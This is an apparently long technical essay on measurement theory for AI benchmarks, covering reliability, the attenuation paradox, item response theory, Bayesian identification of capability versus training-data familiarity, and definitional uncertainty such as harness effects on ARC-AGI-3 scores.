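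A corrected correlation estimates the correlation between two true scores. *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002) criticizes two psychologists for presenting corrected correlations as correlations between constructs. If both tests miss the same part of the construct, the correction does not fix that. It does not improve the tests either, as Schumacker points out in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, but it can show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two measures have little in common. Suppose the two tests that correlate 0.38 are both meant to measure mathematical reasoning. If measurement error alone explained the low correlation, the corrected value should be near 1. If the samples are large enough to trust it, a corrected value of 0.60 means that at least one of the tests also measures something else.

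Both the ceiling and the correction assume that the errors are independent. If a fault in the harness cuts off some of a model's answers on the day the evaluator runs both tests, the errors will be correlated, and the tests may correlate more strongly than the ceiling allows. William Brown raised this kind of objection in 1910. Spearman replied that if somebody is ill while taking both tests, the investigator should design a better experiment.

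### What a longer test buys

The simplest way to raise reliability is to add items of the same kind. Suppose true scores and errors both have a variance of 1 on the original test, so that the reliability is 0.5. If the test becomes k times as long, every test-taker's true total becomes k times as large, and the variance of the true totals rises to k². The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance rises only to k. The reliability is now k²/(k² + k), or k/(k + 1). For any starting reliability ρ, the general rule is:

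new reliability = kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Spearman and Brown independently published this formula, now called the Spearman-Brown formula, in adjacent journal articles in 1910. A test with a reliability of 0.5 needs 4 times as many items to reach 0.8 and 19 times as many to reach 0.95.

Suppose that the true score correlates 0.6 with the construct, and that each has a standard deviation of 1 across the models being compared. If both are linearly related to the observed score with even scatter, then among models with the same observed score, the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.36ρ) for the construct and √(1 − ρ) for the true score, where ρ is the test's reliability.

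| Number of items | Reliability | Remaining SD of the true score | Correlation of score with construct | Remaining SD of the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 4 times as many | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 19 times as many | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The original test reduces the standard deviation of the construct from 1 to 0.91. Quadrupling its length reduces it by a further 0.07, and extending the test indefinitely would remove only another 0.04, even though the uncertainty about the true score would fall to zero. An evaluator's error bar shows the uncertainty about the true score (the table's third column), so it can shrink while the uncertainty about the construct (the last column) hardly changes.

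A test with better content would reduce the uncertainty more. If the true score correlated 0.8 with the construct instead of 0.6, the remaining standard deviation would be 0.82 at the original length, where reliability is only 0.5. The test in the table has to be eight times as long to match that.

In practice nobody knows whether the correlation between the true score and the construct is 0.6, 0.8 or 0.1. An evaluator can estimate a test's reliability from the responses alone, but estimating this correlation requires other evidence, such as the network of relations that Cronbach and Meehl described. The table also assumes that added items are of the same kind as the old ones. If an evaluator adds problems that cover neglected parts of mathematical reasoning, the true score itself changes, and the greater variety may raise its correlation with the construct, in addition to any benefit from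 having more items.

### Reliability as agreement between items

Evaluators rarely estimate reliability by repeating a full test. The most popular coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, can be calculated from a single sitting and depends on how strongly the items correlate. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r between pairs of items, alpha is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is the Spearman–Brown formula with r as the reliability of a single item. With twenty items, alpha is 0.83 if the average correlation is 0.2 and 0.93 if it is 0.4.

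Adding items is only one way to raise alpha. With the number of items fixed, alpha depends entirely on how strongly the items correlate, as *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) explains. The paper is about language models that simulate survey respondents, and it treats a high alpha as a possible warning sign. If the simulated people's answers to different questions correlate strongly but vary less than real people's answers do, the model is producing stereotypes.

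A high alpha can also miss important sources of error. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, reports that models' answers to multiple-choice personality tests often have an alpha above 0.8 but differ between parallel forms of the same test, because they are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. If all the items share a prompt, it affects all the answers together, and its effect appears as agreement among the items.

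A questionnaire for language models can be highly reliable and still be a poor guide to their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written specially for language models, with scales such as boldness and deference. Alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97, and results from independent runs correlated at 0.965 or above, but there was still a gap between the models' self-reports and their behaviour.

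It isn't always clear what a reliability coefficient measures. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for items marked right or wrong, when a language model does the marking. The coefficient was about 0.52 for the model's marks, but an error-free marker would have got practically the same value on the same answers. The value depended mostly on the set of answers, so we can learn little about the judge from it, and even a consistent judge could be wrong.

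### The attenuation paradox

Choosing items that agree more closely makes a test more reliable, but beyond a certain point it makes the test a worse measure of the ability. Harold Gulliksen noticed this problem in 1945, and Jane Loevinger named it the attenuation paradox in 1954. It is a paradox because reliability raises the ceiling on validity, which seems to imply that evaluators should choose the items that agree most.

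Suppose an evaluator gives models ten varied math problems. A model's ability is its chance of solving any one of them, and abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correlation between any two problems is then 1/3, the reliability of the total score is 0.83, and the total correlates 0.91 with ability. The evaluator then replaces the varied problems with ten wordings of a single problem. Every model with an ability above 0.5 solves all ten wordings, and every other model solves none. The items now correlate perfectly and the reliability is 1, but the only possible scores are 0 and 10. A model at 0.51 gets the same score as one at 0.99, and the correlation between total score and ability falls to 0.87.

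This example assumes that ability alone determines which models solve the repeated problem, so it overstates how well the problem measures ability. In practice, a model might also solve it because its training data included something similar. If a model with ability 0.7 had a 70% chance of being able to solve this problem, and then solved either every wording or none, the scores would still agree perfectly, but their correlation with ability would be 0.58, the same as for a single item.

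Engelhard (1993) reports in *What Is the Attenuation Paradox?* that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker described the all-or-nothing case in 1946. If items of equal difficulty were perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all. Gulliksen had seen that test scores vary most, and so are most reliable, when half the test-takers get zero and the other half get everything right, and that nobody would want such a test. Yet in the same article he advised test-makers who wanted high reliability to use highly correlated items of equal difficulty. Engelhard adds in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* that Gulliksen left the problem out of his 1950 textbook. Tucker was amazed at how low the reliability of single items had to be for the best measurement, but he still thought it safer to make it too high than too low.

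Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the effect was real but that people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in actual achievement and aptitude tests. Part of the apparent loss comes from using an ordinary correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits. When items agree very closely, average scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, so a straight line fits badly even if the scores follow the curve exactly. Lord found that using a coefficient that allows for curves narrows the range of conditions in which the paradox occurs but doesn't eliminate it. In the example of the ten wordings, the loss remains because no curve would predict ability from scores of 0 and 10 any better than a line does.

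Lord's earlier calculations help explain why ordinary tests usually avoid this problem. In *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952), he considered tests of 100 medium-difficulty items. Correlations of only 0.20 between items, on a measure designed for right-or-wrong answers, were enough to give a reliability of 0.94. He concluded that the curve has a negligible effect on such tests unless their items correlate much more strongly than usual. Items may correlate that strongly in AI benchmarks that contain near-duplicates, such as MGSM, which has ten versions of each problem.

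Lord also thought that a single validity coefficient was the wrong measure, because it averages over test-takers for whom a test may work very differently. He cared about how well a test separates test-takers near the cutoff for a decision. The ten wordings are useless for ranking the better models, but they separate models above 0.5 from those below it without error. For a decision that depends only on whether a model has passed that level, they are better than the ten varied problems.

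Near-duplicate items can cause a different problem when the construct has several parts. Suppose that mathematical reasoning consists equally of calculating and proving, and that the two skills correlate 0.3 across models. Each item tests one skill, with noise that has four times the variance of the skill. A test with ten calculations and ten proofs has a reliability of 0.76 and correlates 0.87 with mathematical reasoning. Replacing the proofs with ten more calculations raises the reliability to 0.83 but lowers the correlation with mathematical reasoning to 0.74, because the test now leaves out half the construct. Lord's reply doesn't solve this problem, which doesn't depend on the shape of any curve.

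A common way of refining tests can gradually narrow what they measure. As Traub recounts, Marion Richardson showed in 1936 that rejecting items that correlate weakly with the total score raises the reliability of a test of fixed length. If a mathematics test starts with more calculations than proofs, the proofs will tend to correlate less with the total, so the evaluator will reject them first.

### Tests that choose their own items

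Item response theory replaces the single average with a model of each answer. In this model, the chance of a correct answer depends on properties of the item and on the test-taker's ability, which is a latent variable (an unobserved quantity that statisticians infer from the pattern of responses). In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), where θ is the ability and β is the item's difficulty, so the chance is 50% when the two are equal. Other versions add a discrimination parameter for each item, which measures how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

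This has practical advantages over a plain average. Evaluators can place models that took different items on the same ability scale, and the standard error can differ between weak and strong models. The theory also shows which items are most informative. In the Rasch model, an item's information about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is greatest, at 0.25, when P is 50%, and falls to 0.0099 when P is 99%. To bring the standard error down to 0.3, an evaluator needs about 45 items if P is 50% for each, or about 1,120 if P is 99%.

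Computerised adaptive testing uses this to shorten tests. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes how the evaluator selects the most informative item for the current estimate of ability, gives it to the model, updates the estimate, and repeats these steps until the estimate is precise enough. The chapter cites work in which 50 questions per benchmark led to decisions about as accurate as a full evaluation, with 99.9% fewer queries. Before adaptive testing can start, a pilot group of models has to answer the items so that the evaluator can estimate how difficult each item is.

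"Informative" here means informative about the latent variable as the statistical model specifies it. Lord wrote that because we can observe only the responses, a usable definition of ability has to state how ability relates to them. His theory requires the items to share only one common factor, and he recognised that some data would not meet its conditions. A bad fit can therefore show that the items don't measure a single thing, which the classical equation can never do, but a good fit doesn't identify what they measure. Under Lord's assumptions, ability and the true score rank test-takers in the same order, so if the true score reflects familiarity with the items, the latent ability does too.

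Adaptive selection can reinforce a bias in the content of a test. Suppose a pool has 900 word problems and 100 proofs, and the evaluator fits a model with one ability. The word problems will largely define that ability, and the proofs may have a low discrimination, say 0.5 against 1.5 for the word problems. Information is proportional to the square of the discrimination, so at equal difficulty a word problem counts as nine times as informative as a proof, and the procedure will hardly ever select a proof. An evaluator who thinks proofs are essential can set a quota for them or model two abilities, but has to base that decision on a view of mathematical reasoning, not on the information formula.

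Some statisticians are content to use latent variables without claiming much about them. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* describes them as technical tools in adaptive testing. Treating them this way is enough for predicting the result of a long test from a short one, and researchers often judge adaptive tests by how well they do this. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) adds the length of a language model's written reasoning to an ordinary item response model. Each language model answered ten questions, and the procedure then repeatedly picked the most informative question left. The researchers treated the ability estimate from all the questions as the truth, and in most cases their method came closer to it than the ordinary model did with the same number of questions.

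The comparison with the full set of questions shows that the adaptive test is efficient, but it could not have revealed a fault in the full set. If exposure to the questions in training explains the scores on the full set, a good adaptive test will estimate that exposure with fewer questions. An evaluator could instead assign probabilities to several rival explanations of what the questions measure, but Bayesian updating cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same responses.

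## What does Bayesian updating do with doubt about what is measured?

Bayesian statistics lets an evaluator's calculation include doubt about what a test measures. The evaluator lists hypotheses, gives each a probability before seeing any scores (the prior), and revises those probabilities after seeing the scores (the posterior). The hypotheses may be about how often a model answers correctly, which is all an ordinary error bar covers, or about why it does.

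### How scores change the odds

For two hypotheses, the rule for updating is:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the scores under hypothesis 1 ÷ probability of the scores under hypothesis 2)

Suppose an evaluator thinks that a model's chance of solving a word problem is equally likely to be 80% or 60%. The model then solves 80 problems out of 100. The ratio of the probability of this result under 80% to its probability under 60% is (0.8/0.6)^80 × (0.2/0.4)^20, or about 9,400, so the odds in favour of 80% rise from even to about 9,400 to 1.

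Suppose the evaluator is sure that the model's accuracy is 80% but has two explanations for it. Either the model works through each problem and gets a fifth of them wrong, or it saw four fifths of the problems in training and can solve only those. If the evaluator has no idea which problems the model would get wrong under either explanation, both give every problem an 80% chance of success. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 after one problem or 10,000, so the odds between reasoning and recall never change.

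In *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, Florens and Simoni (2021) call two settings of a statistical model observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible result. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in any two equivalent settings. In the example, the success rate is identified but its explanation is not. Florens and Simoni credit Kadane (1974) with observing that identification depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the data, so it is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. Identification does depend on which data the evaluator collects, so marks on freshly written problems might separate reasoning from recall.

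A Bayesian calculation does not reveal this problem. A 2014 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, describes a Bayesian model as identified in the broadest sense if its posterior is proper, meaning that its total probability is finite. A proper prior is enough to ensure this, and Florens and Simoni cite Lindley's 1971 remark that non-identification therefore causes no real difficulty for Bayesians. This is true of the calculation, but Poirier (1998) warns in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. An evaluator who began with even odds between reasoning and recall would still report a 50% probability of reasoning after 10,000 problems, and readers could mistake this starting assumption for a finding.

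### Capability plus familiarity

Usually a score reflects some reasoning and some recall, and the doubt is about how much of each. Suppose that a model's true score is the sum of two parts:

true score = capability + familiarity effect

Here capability means the share of the problems that the model would solve if it had never seen anything like them, and the familiarity effect is how much its training on similar problems adds to that share. Before the test, the evaluator expects a capability of 0.60 and a familiarity effect of 0.10, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. The evaluator also assumes that the two are independent and normally distributed, which is an approximation because a share can't go below 0 or above 1. The model scores 0.80.

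The score is 0.10 higher than the 0.70 the evaluator expected. Since the evaluator was equally unsure about capability and the familiarity effect, the surplus is split equally between them. If the score came from unlimited items, the new estimates are 0.65 for capability and 0.15 for the familiarity effect. With only 100 items, some of the surplus may be luck, so the capability estimate rises only to 0.646.

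The posterior variance of capability is c − c²/(c + f + s²), where c and f are the prior variances of capability and the familiarity effect, and s is the standard error of the score. The last column of the table assumes that the evaluator has other evidence about familiarity, which reduces the standard deviation of the familiarity effect from 0.10 to 0.02.

| Number of items | Standard error of the score | SD of capability, familiarity known to within 0.10 | SD of capability, familiarity known to within 0.02 |
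|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.071 | 0.020 |

The first 100 items reduce the standard deviation of capability from 0.100 to 0.073, and unlimited further items would reduce it only to 0.071. With better knowledge of familiarity, 100 items reduce it to 0.041.

*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) describes an example of Poirier's with the same structure, in which each observation is the sum of a target, an unknown bias and random noise. The data identify only the sum of the target and the bias. Poirier's "free lunch" warning, that data can leave beliefs about some quantities unchanged, applies here to the difference between capability and the familiarity effect. The evaluator expects a difference of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.141,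 both before and after the test, whatever the score and however many items there were.

The standard deviation of capability falls even though the data don't identify capability. Florens and Simoni explain that data can inform a quantity indirectly if the prior links it to something the data do identify. Capability is part of the true score, so learning the true score restricts what capability can plausibly be. But the prior had already determined what the evaluator would believe about capability for each possible true score, and the items only determine which of those beliefs applies.

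People with different priors can therefore disagree more as the scores come in. Suppose a second evaluator has the same prior for capability but expects a familiarity effect of 0.20. The observed score of 0.80 is what that evaluator expected, so the capability estimate stays at 0.60. A third evaluator, again with the same prior for capability, expects a familiarity effect of zero, also with a standard deviation of 0.10, and ends up with an estimate of 0.70. The second and third evaluators agreed about capability before the test but disagree by 0.10 after unlimited items.

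### Treating familiarity as zero

Most evaluators leave a familiarity effect out of their calculations. If they then read the error bar around a score as an error bar for capability, they are in effect using a prior that puts all its probability on a familiarity effect of zero. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (Gustafson and Greenland, 2009) makes this argument about epidemiology. In one of its examples, researchers study whether exposure to silica causes lung cancer but have no data on smoking, which also causes it. A conventional interval for the effect of silica is an extreme Bayesian interval that assigns all the probability to a single value of the bias, and it quickly becomes less reliable as the real bias moves away from that value.

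Gustafson and Greenland judge intervals by how often they would contain the true value for a laboratory that studies many different things. Suppose a laboratory tests many models, whose capabilities and familiarity effects vary as the first evaluator's prior describes. For each model, it reports the ordinary 95% interval around the score as an interval for capability. If the standard error is 4 points, as with 100 items, about 37% of these intervals will contain the model's capability. If it is 0.4 points, as with 10,000 items, only about 4% will. The additional items narrow the intervals around a score that is usually too high, so fewer intervals contain the capability.

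If a laboratory used the correct prior for familiarity, its intervals would contain the model's true capability 95% of the time with either number of items, but they would be wide. For the model that scored 0.80 on unlimited items, the interval would run from about 0.51 to 0.79.

Nobody knows the correct prior. Gustafson and Greenland simulated 500,000 studies of a quantity that the data identified, and tried seven differently wrong priors. Depending on the prior, about 90% to 97% of the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value, and the worst results came from priors that were too narrow. They conclude that it's safer to use a prior that is too wide. The choice of prior matters more when the data don't identify the quantity, because more data will not make up for a bad prior.

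Earlier studies can also improve a prior, and Gustafson and Greenland recommend using them when they are similar enough. To improve the prior for familiarity, though, they would have to measure its effect separately. A thousand earlier scores on similar benchmarks would show how the sum of capability and familiarity varies between models, but not how much of that sum comes from each.

### A region, and a prior inside it

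Data can rule out some values of a quantity without determining which remaining value is correct. Suppose a school records pupils' ages in completed years, and the recorded ages average 9.4. The pupils' true average age is somewhere between 9.4 and 10.4. Recording the ages of a million more pupils would determine the 9.4 more exactly, but the range would still be a year wide. (Jiang uses an example of this form, adapted from the econometricians Moon and Schorfheide.) Statisticians call such a quantity partially identified, and call the range its identification region, or identified set. Kline and Tamer (2016) say that this set "exhausts the information" that the data contain about the quantity.

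The familiarity example has a similar region if the evaluator can put firm limits on the effect. Suppose familiarity can only raise the score, and by at most 0.30. A true score of exactly 0.80 then means that capability is between 0.50 and 0.80. No score on this benchmark can favor one value in that range over another, so their relative probabilities depend on the prior. Consider an evaluator whose prior for capability has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and who considers every familiarity effect from 0 to 0.30 equally likely. This evaluator will assign a probability of 83% to capability being below 0.70. An evaluator with a prior mean of 0.75 and the same other assumptions will assign 44%. If a decision depends on whether capability reaches 0.70, the two will disagree about it even with unlimited data and the same limits on familiarity.

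*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) describes how intervals behave in these conditions as the sample grows. Frequentist confidence sets, which don't use a prior, extend a little beyond the estimated region, while Bayesian sets of the most probable values leave out part of it. For the evaluator with the prior mean of 0.60, the 95% interval of most probable values runs from 0.50 to about 0.75. The evaluator would report that a capability of 0.78 is outside this interval, although the scores are compatible with it and only the prior makes it improbable. A reader may well assume that the scores excluded it.

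However, "the prior decides" is slightly too strong. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, investigated whether data can affect the distribution inside the region as well as the region's limits. One of his examples is a randomised trial in which some patients, called never-takers, refuse the treatment whatever their assignment, and others, called always-takers, take it regardless. Nobody can observe how never-takers would do with the treatment or how always-takers would do without it. If the remaining 60% of patients follow their assignment, the data can only narrow the average effect of the treatment to an interval 0.4 wide, on a scale from −1 to 1.

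The trial does show how the other 40% divide into never-takers and always-takers, and this split affects the posterior. With a 35%/5% split, most of the uncertainty comes from one unknown average, and Gustafson's posterior is flat across three quarters of the interval. With a 25%/15% split, two unknown averages partly cancel out, and the posterior is more concentrated in the middle of the same interval.

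The data had little influence inside the region. An unlimited sample typically made the posterior density at the true value 2.4% higher than knowing the interval alone would have. In Gustafson's other example, on genes and environmental exposure, the gain was about 0.3%. Using the prior carefully helped more. In the trial example, someone who knew only the interval typically did about 9% better with a proper posterior than by treating all values in the interval as equally likely. But Gustafson's comparison assumed that the true values follow the prior, which an evaluator who is guessing about familiarity can't count on.

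### A limit on what scores can reveal

The levelling off in the table is an instance of a general result in information theory, called the data processing inequality. Let C be the construct, T the true score and X the observed score. Suppose that, once T is fixed, the chance errors that turn T into X have nothing to do with C. Then:

I(C; X) ≤ I(C; T)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The observed score X can't carry more information about the construct C than the true score T does. X adds only chance error to T, so someone who knows both scores knows no more about C than someone who knows only T, and someone who knows only X can't know more than someone who knows both.

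For normal distributions, each bit of mutual information halves the standard deviation. In the familiarity example, 100 items give 1.9 bits of information about the true score and 0.45 bits about capability. With 10,000 items, the figures are 5.1 and 0.50. Information about the true score grows without limit as the evaluator adds items, but information about capability never exceeds half a bit, so the standard deviation of capability cannot fall below 0.100/√2, or 0.071. If the evaluator knows the familiarity effect to within 0.02, the limit rises to 2.35 bits.

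This limit remains even when the scores contain no error, unlike the ceiling that reliability puts on correlations. It also applies to any later analysis of the scores, since a regression or an adaptive procedure uses only the information in them.

An evaluator can get past the limit only by recording something other than the total score. A list of which items the model solved contains more information than the total, and a transcript of its working contains more still, but each has its own limit. For the list, T becomes the model's chance of success on every item instead of a single true score, and the evaluator would learn only those chances, even from unlimited runs.

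### When every hypothesis is wrong

So far we have assumed that one of the evaluator's hypotheses is true. Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of the possibilities it allows matches the process that produced the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that under fairly general conditions the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on whichever allowed possibility is closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a result's true probability to the probability the hypothesis gives it. Hypotheses that give low probability to common results have a high divergence.

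Suppose a model solves 78% of problems, and an evaluator considers only the hypotheses that it solves 70% or 90%. If it gets 78 out of 100 right, the evidence favours 70% by about 96 to 1. At the same success rate on 1,000 problems, the odds would be more than 10^19 to 1. The evaluator would be practically certain of a false hypothesis. A posterior probability only compares a hypothesis with the others considered, so it can be close to 1 for a false hypothesis if the others fit the data much worse.

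The same thing can happen when the evaluator is wrong about what kind of thing the test measures. Suppose a model solves 90% of algebra problems and 50% of geometry problems, but the evaluator assumes it has a single mathematical ability and therefore the same chance of solving every problem. On a benchmark that is 70% algebra and 30% geometry, the closest single number is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. On one that is 30% algebra and 70% geometry, it is 62%. With 10,000 problems in each benchmark, the posterior would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on the first and 0.5 points on the second.

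Both results are very precise, and the gap between them is more than twenty times the uncertainty in either, although the model is the same. Each percentage is a correct average score for its benchmark, but neither is the model's chance of solving any individual problem on either benchmark. The gap comes entirely from the choice of problems.

Misspecification also affects the width of the posterior, which generally no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample (Bochkina, 2022, *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*). Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, warn that Bayesian intervals may then be too optimistic to be of practical use, and propose a modified posterior that gives intervals of the right width. However, these intervals are designed to contain the value at which the model comes closest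 to the truth. For the two mathematics benchmarks, those values are 78% and 62%, so the corrected intervals would still be around different numbers.

Some wrong assumptions don't distort the estimate an analyst cares about. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an analyst who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still estimate the relation between two variables correctly if there are enough data. An evaluator can tolerate a mistake about how errors are distributed more easily than a mistake about whether there is one ability or two.

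### Putting the doubt into the model

A Bayesian can reply that these difficulties come from leaving things out of the statistical model, and that adding them is the remedy. This works well for algebra and geometry. If the evaluator's statistical model includes a separate ability for each topic, 10,000 problems will show that the AI solves about 90% of the algebra problems and 50% of the geometry problems, to within about a percentage point, whichever benchmark they come from. This works because the evaluator knows the topic of each problem, so the data contain the distinction that the new statistical model needs.

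Adding a familiarity effect doesn't have the same result, because the scores can't be used to separate it from capability. It does represent the evaluator's uncertainty more accurately, changing the capability estimate from exactly 0.80 to 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.071.

The evaluator might also be unsure whether there is a familiarity effect. Suppose one hypothesis is that there is none, and the other uses the first evaluator's prior for the effect, with a mean of 0.10. A true score of exactly 0.80 favours familiarity by about 4 to 1, because a score that high would be more surprising from capability alone. Further items would not change this ratio, since it comes entirely from the priors. If the two hypotheses began with even odds, averaging over them gives a capability of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.087. Allowing for doubt about whether familiarity matters therefore makes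 the evaluator less certain about capability, even with unlimited items.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *On Bayesian Oracle Properties*, advise averaging of this kind when several models fit the data equally well. Choosing just one of them can mislead, even if it is the simplest. In their example, the data show only that an average lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the true value is 0.1. The hypothesis that the average is exactly 0 is simple and fits the data, but it is false. Similarly, the hypothesis that there is no familiarity effect requires one fewer quantity and can account for any true score, so an evaluator who prefers simple models would tend to choose it and report a capability of 0.80.

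In *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, Cademartori (2023) studied how adding parameters to a Bayesian model affects two properties. He measures identifiability by the mutual information between the parameters and the data. Falsifiability is how easily analysts can detect that the model fits the data badly. He found that adding parameters tends to reduce at least one of the two, and that additions that protect one are more likely to reduce the other.

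In his simplest example, he adds a second predictor to a regression with two observations. If the two predictors are closely correlated, the data no longer determine the effect of the first. If they are uncorrelated, the first predictor's effect remains clear, but the model's predictions become vaguer, so a poor fit is harder to detect.

The familiarity example loosely shows both drawbacks. Unlimited items determine capability exactly if the model omits the familiarity effect, but leave a standard deviation of 0.071 if it includes the effect. Including it also makes a true score of 0.95 less of a warning. An evaluator who expected 0.60 from capability alone, with a standard deviation of 0.10, would find that score 3.5 standard deviations above expectation and suspect that something was wrong. With the familiarity effect, the expected score is 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.141, so 0.95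 is only 1.8 standard deviations above expectation.

Cademartori's bounds may be loose in a particular case, and he doesn't conclude that analysts should keep their models small. He finds that larger models can still be useful if analysts look at how the parameters are related as well as at each one separately. For example, the evaluator doesn't know capability or the familiarity effect, but does know that they add up to 0.80. If somebody later shows that the familiarity effect is 0.12, capability must be 0.68.

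### Hypotheses that nobody included

Updating redistributes probability among the hypotheses on the evaluator's list. A hypothesis that isn't on the list has a probability of zero before and after the test, whatever the scores are. For example, if the evaluator hasn't considered that the scoring script might reject some correct answers, then after updating they will attribute the lost marks to low capability.

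An evaluator can reasonably allow for an incomplete list of hypotheses by adding "something else" with a probability of, say, 10%. But updating requires knowing how probable the scores are under each hypothesis, and "something else" is not specific enough to determine that. The evaluator would have to make up a number, and whether the 10% rose or fell would depend on the number chosen.

Analysts usually discover missing hypotheses by checking their current model. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi have argued that such checking is essential to Bayesian practice, although it doesn't itself update probabilities. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst uses the fitted model to simulate new data and compares them with the real data. If the two differ in an important way, the analyst looks for a better model.

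The evaluator who assumed a single mathematical ability could run such a check. Checking the total score would find nothing wrong, because the fitted model predicts 78% and the real score is 78%. Checking the two topics separately would reveal the problem, because the fitted model predicts 78% on both, while the real results are 90% and 50%, a gap more than forty times as large as chance would usually produce. This second check works only if the evaluator thinks to compare the topics and has a record of which topic each problem belongs to.

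Checks of this kind can reveal misspecification, but not that a quantity isn't identified. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible result, data simulated from them will look the same, so both hypotheses will pass or fail every check together. An evaluator who never thought of familiarity would conclude after unlimited items that the model's capability is exactly 0.80. The simulated marks would match the real ones, and the only hint of a problem would be a somewhat higher score than expected.

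## How much uncertainty comes from a loose definition?

In the examples so far, a model's true score was one number, such as 0.80, even when nobody could tell what explained it. But evaluators often describe what they are measuring too loosely to determine a single number. "The model's score on this benchmark" may fit several numbers, depending on which version of the system they test, which answers they accept and the test conditions. Metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty.

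### A ball that isn't quite round

The JCGM defines definitional uncertainty as the part of measurement uncertainty that results from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand, the quantity being measured. It is the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice for that measurand, however good the instrument.

Suppose an engineer asks for the diameter of a slightly flattened steel ball that measures 19.98 mm from pole to pole and 20.02 mm across the equator. A gauge accurate to 0.001 mm will give different readings in different directions, all of them correct, and a better gauge will not bring them closer together. The engineer can remove the spread by asking for the average diameter over all directions, or the largest one, but these are different measurands with different values.

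A definition that is good enough for a crude measurement can be too loose for a precise one. Bokulich and Parker, in *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, give the example of a metal bar, whose length changes with temperature. A steel bar one metre long grows by roughly 0.012 mm per degree. Somebody with a tape measure can ignore this, but somebody with an instrument accurate to 0.001 mm has to specify a temperature.

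Metrologists are arguing about whether the official definition of "uncertainty" should allow for cases like the flattened ball. Since 1993, the standard guide has defined measurement uncertainty as a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. A 2023 introduction to the guide instead describes it as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after a measurement, and some metrologists want the next edition of the international vocabulary to adopt this wording. In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) object that "the true value" implies there is only one, whereas most measurands in daily life have some definitional uncertainty, and that the new wording turns a mathematical quantity into a state of mind. They would keep the old definition but broaden it to include mathematical descriptions other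 than a single parameter.

Their point about single values applies to AI evaluations. If two evaluators get different scores because they tested a model in different ways, both scores may be correct, and there may be no single true score to be uncertain about.

### Which system?

An evaluator who names a model may mean its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to text), a persona (the character it answers as), or the model together with its harness. If a prompt tells a model to answer as a nine-year-old would, its arithmetic score may drop even though its weights are the same. One product name can also cover several versions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access to both the final version and a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a June 2026 evaluation.

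The harness can make a very large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026, the benchmark's organisers published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

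| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The announcement has no error bars, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 35 points at every level of effort. More games or more runs would make both scores more precise but leave them just as far apart. The table also shows that a detail can matter under one definition and hardly at all under another. The level of effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 points in the other.

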